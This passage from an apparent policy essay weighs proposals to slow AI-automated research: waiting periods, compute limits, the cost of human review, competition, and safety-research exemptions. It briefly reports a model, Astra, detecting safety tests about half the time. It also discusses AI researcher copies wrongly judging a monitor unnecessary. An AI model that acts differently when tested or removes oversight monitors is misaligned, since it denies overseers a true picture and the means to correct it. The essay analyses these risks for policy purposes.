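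The waiting period has a more basic flaw for an imitated researcher, because it starts when a company has a more capable model, and running a thousand more copies of the same researcher doesn't make the model more capable. Another of Amodei's principles has the same flaw. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety than limit computing power. A faithful copy might never pass such a threshold, since it is only as able as the person. Lifland favours limits on the computing power used for AI research, which would restrict how many copies could run and how fast, whatever their ability.

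Others object to who would be in charge. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who fears that everything would depend on a regulator nobody had checked and that large companies would end up writing the rules. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

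Any speed limit also requires something to measure. According to the newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has published a record of how well its base models predict text and suggested using it to pace development. People could use that record to help judge whether models were improving too quickly, but not to measure how much of the models' work went unchecked.

### What the human share costs

Any proposal that leaves some work to people gives up much of the speed. Suppose 10% of a research project has to happen at human speed, and copies do the rest 100 times faster. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of its original time, which makes it about 9 times faster, and even much faster copies couldn't make it more than 10 times faster.

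| Share of work at human speed | Total gain if the rest is 100 times faster | Total gain if the rest is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 91 times |
| 10% | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

A project that used to take a year would take about 40 days, and people would be working for more than 36 of them. If the human share is review, reviewers who used to spend a tenth of their time on the project would now spend 92%. The institution could start a second project while the first waits for review, but it would need more reviewers to finish both at that pace. So a ninefold gain is close to the most that one team of reviewers can support, though a gain of that size would still be welcome in almost any field.

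A rival that drops the human share could get the full hundredfold gain, at least for a while. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company waits, its competitors may win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of them 12 days before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay.

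A waiting period could directly help competitors. If a company could sell a new model but not use it for its own AI research, its rivals could use the model first. Anthropic has avoided this for now by also pausing the general release of new frontier models. To prevent it, a law would have to cover both internal research use and public release.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common argument that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might not shrink much. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink it more but probably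 not close it. Even if these rough estimates are right, a lead of several months is too short to allow a long slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an agreement with China.

Extra time also helps only if people can use it to learn something. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because of its Astra model's hacking ability. But Astra detected safety tests about half the time, and OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company they couldn't say whether it was safe.

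Delay can also do harm, especially when the delayed work would make AI safer. Amodei's waiting period therefore exempts safety research, as does Anthropic's own 14-day rule. The exemption is sensible, but companies would have to decide which research qualifies. For example, research on making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for building the next one.

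Some safety research proposals are also among those that most need careful review. If a copied researcher suggests adding a monitor to the existing ones, the company can usually try it at once, because a faulty monitor will mostly cause false alarms. But if the copy concludes that a new model is safe enough to release, or that an old monitor is no longer needed, a mistake could remove the protection that would have caught it. The company could let copies do both kinds of research at full speed and require human review only before it acts on the second kind.
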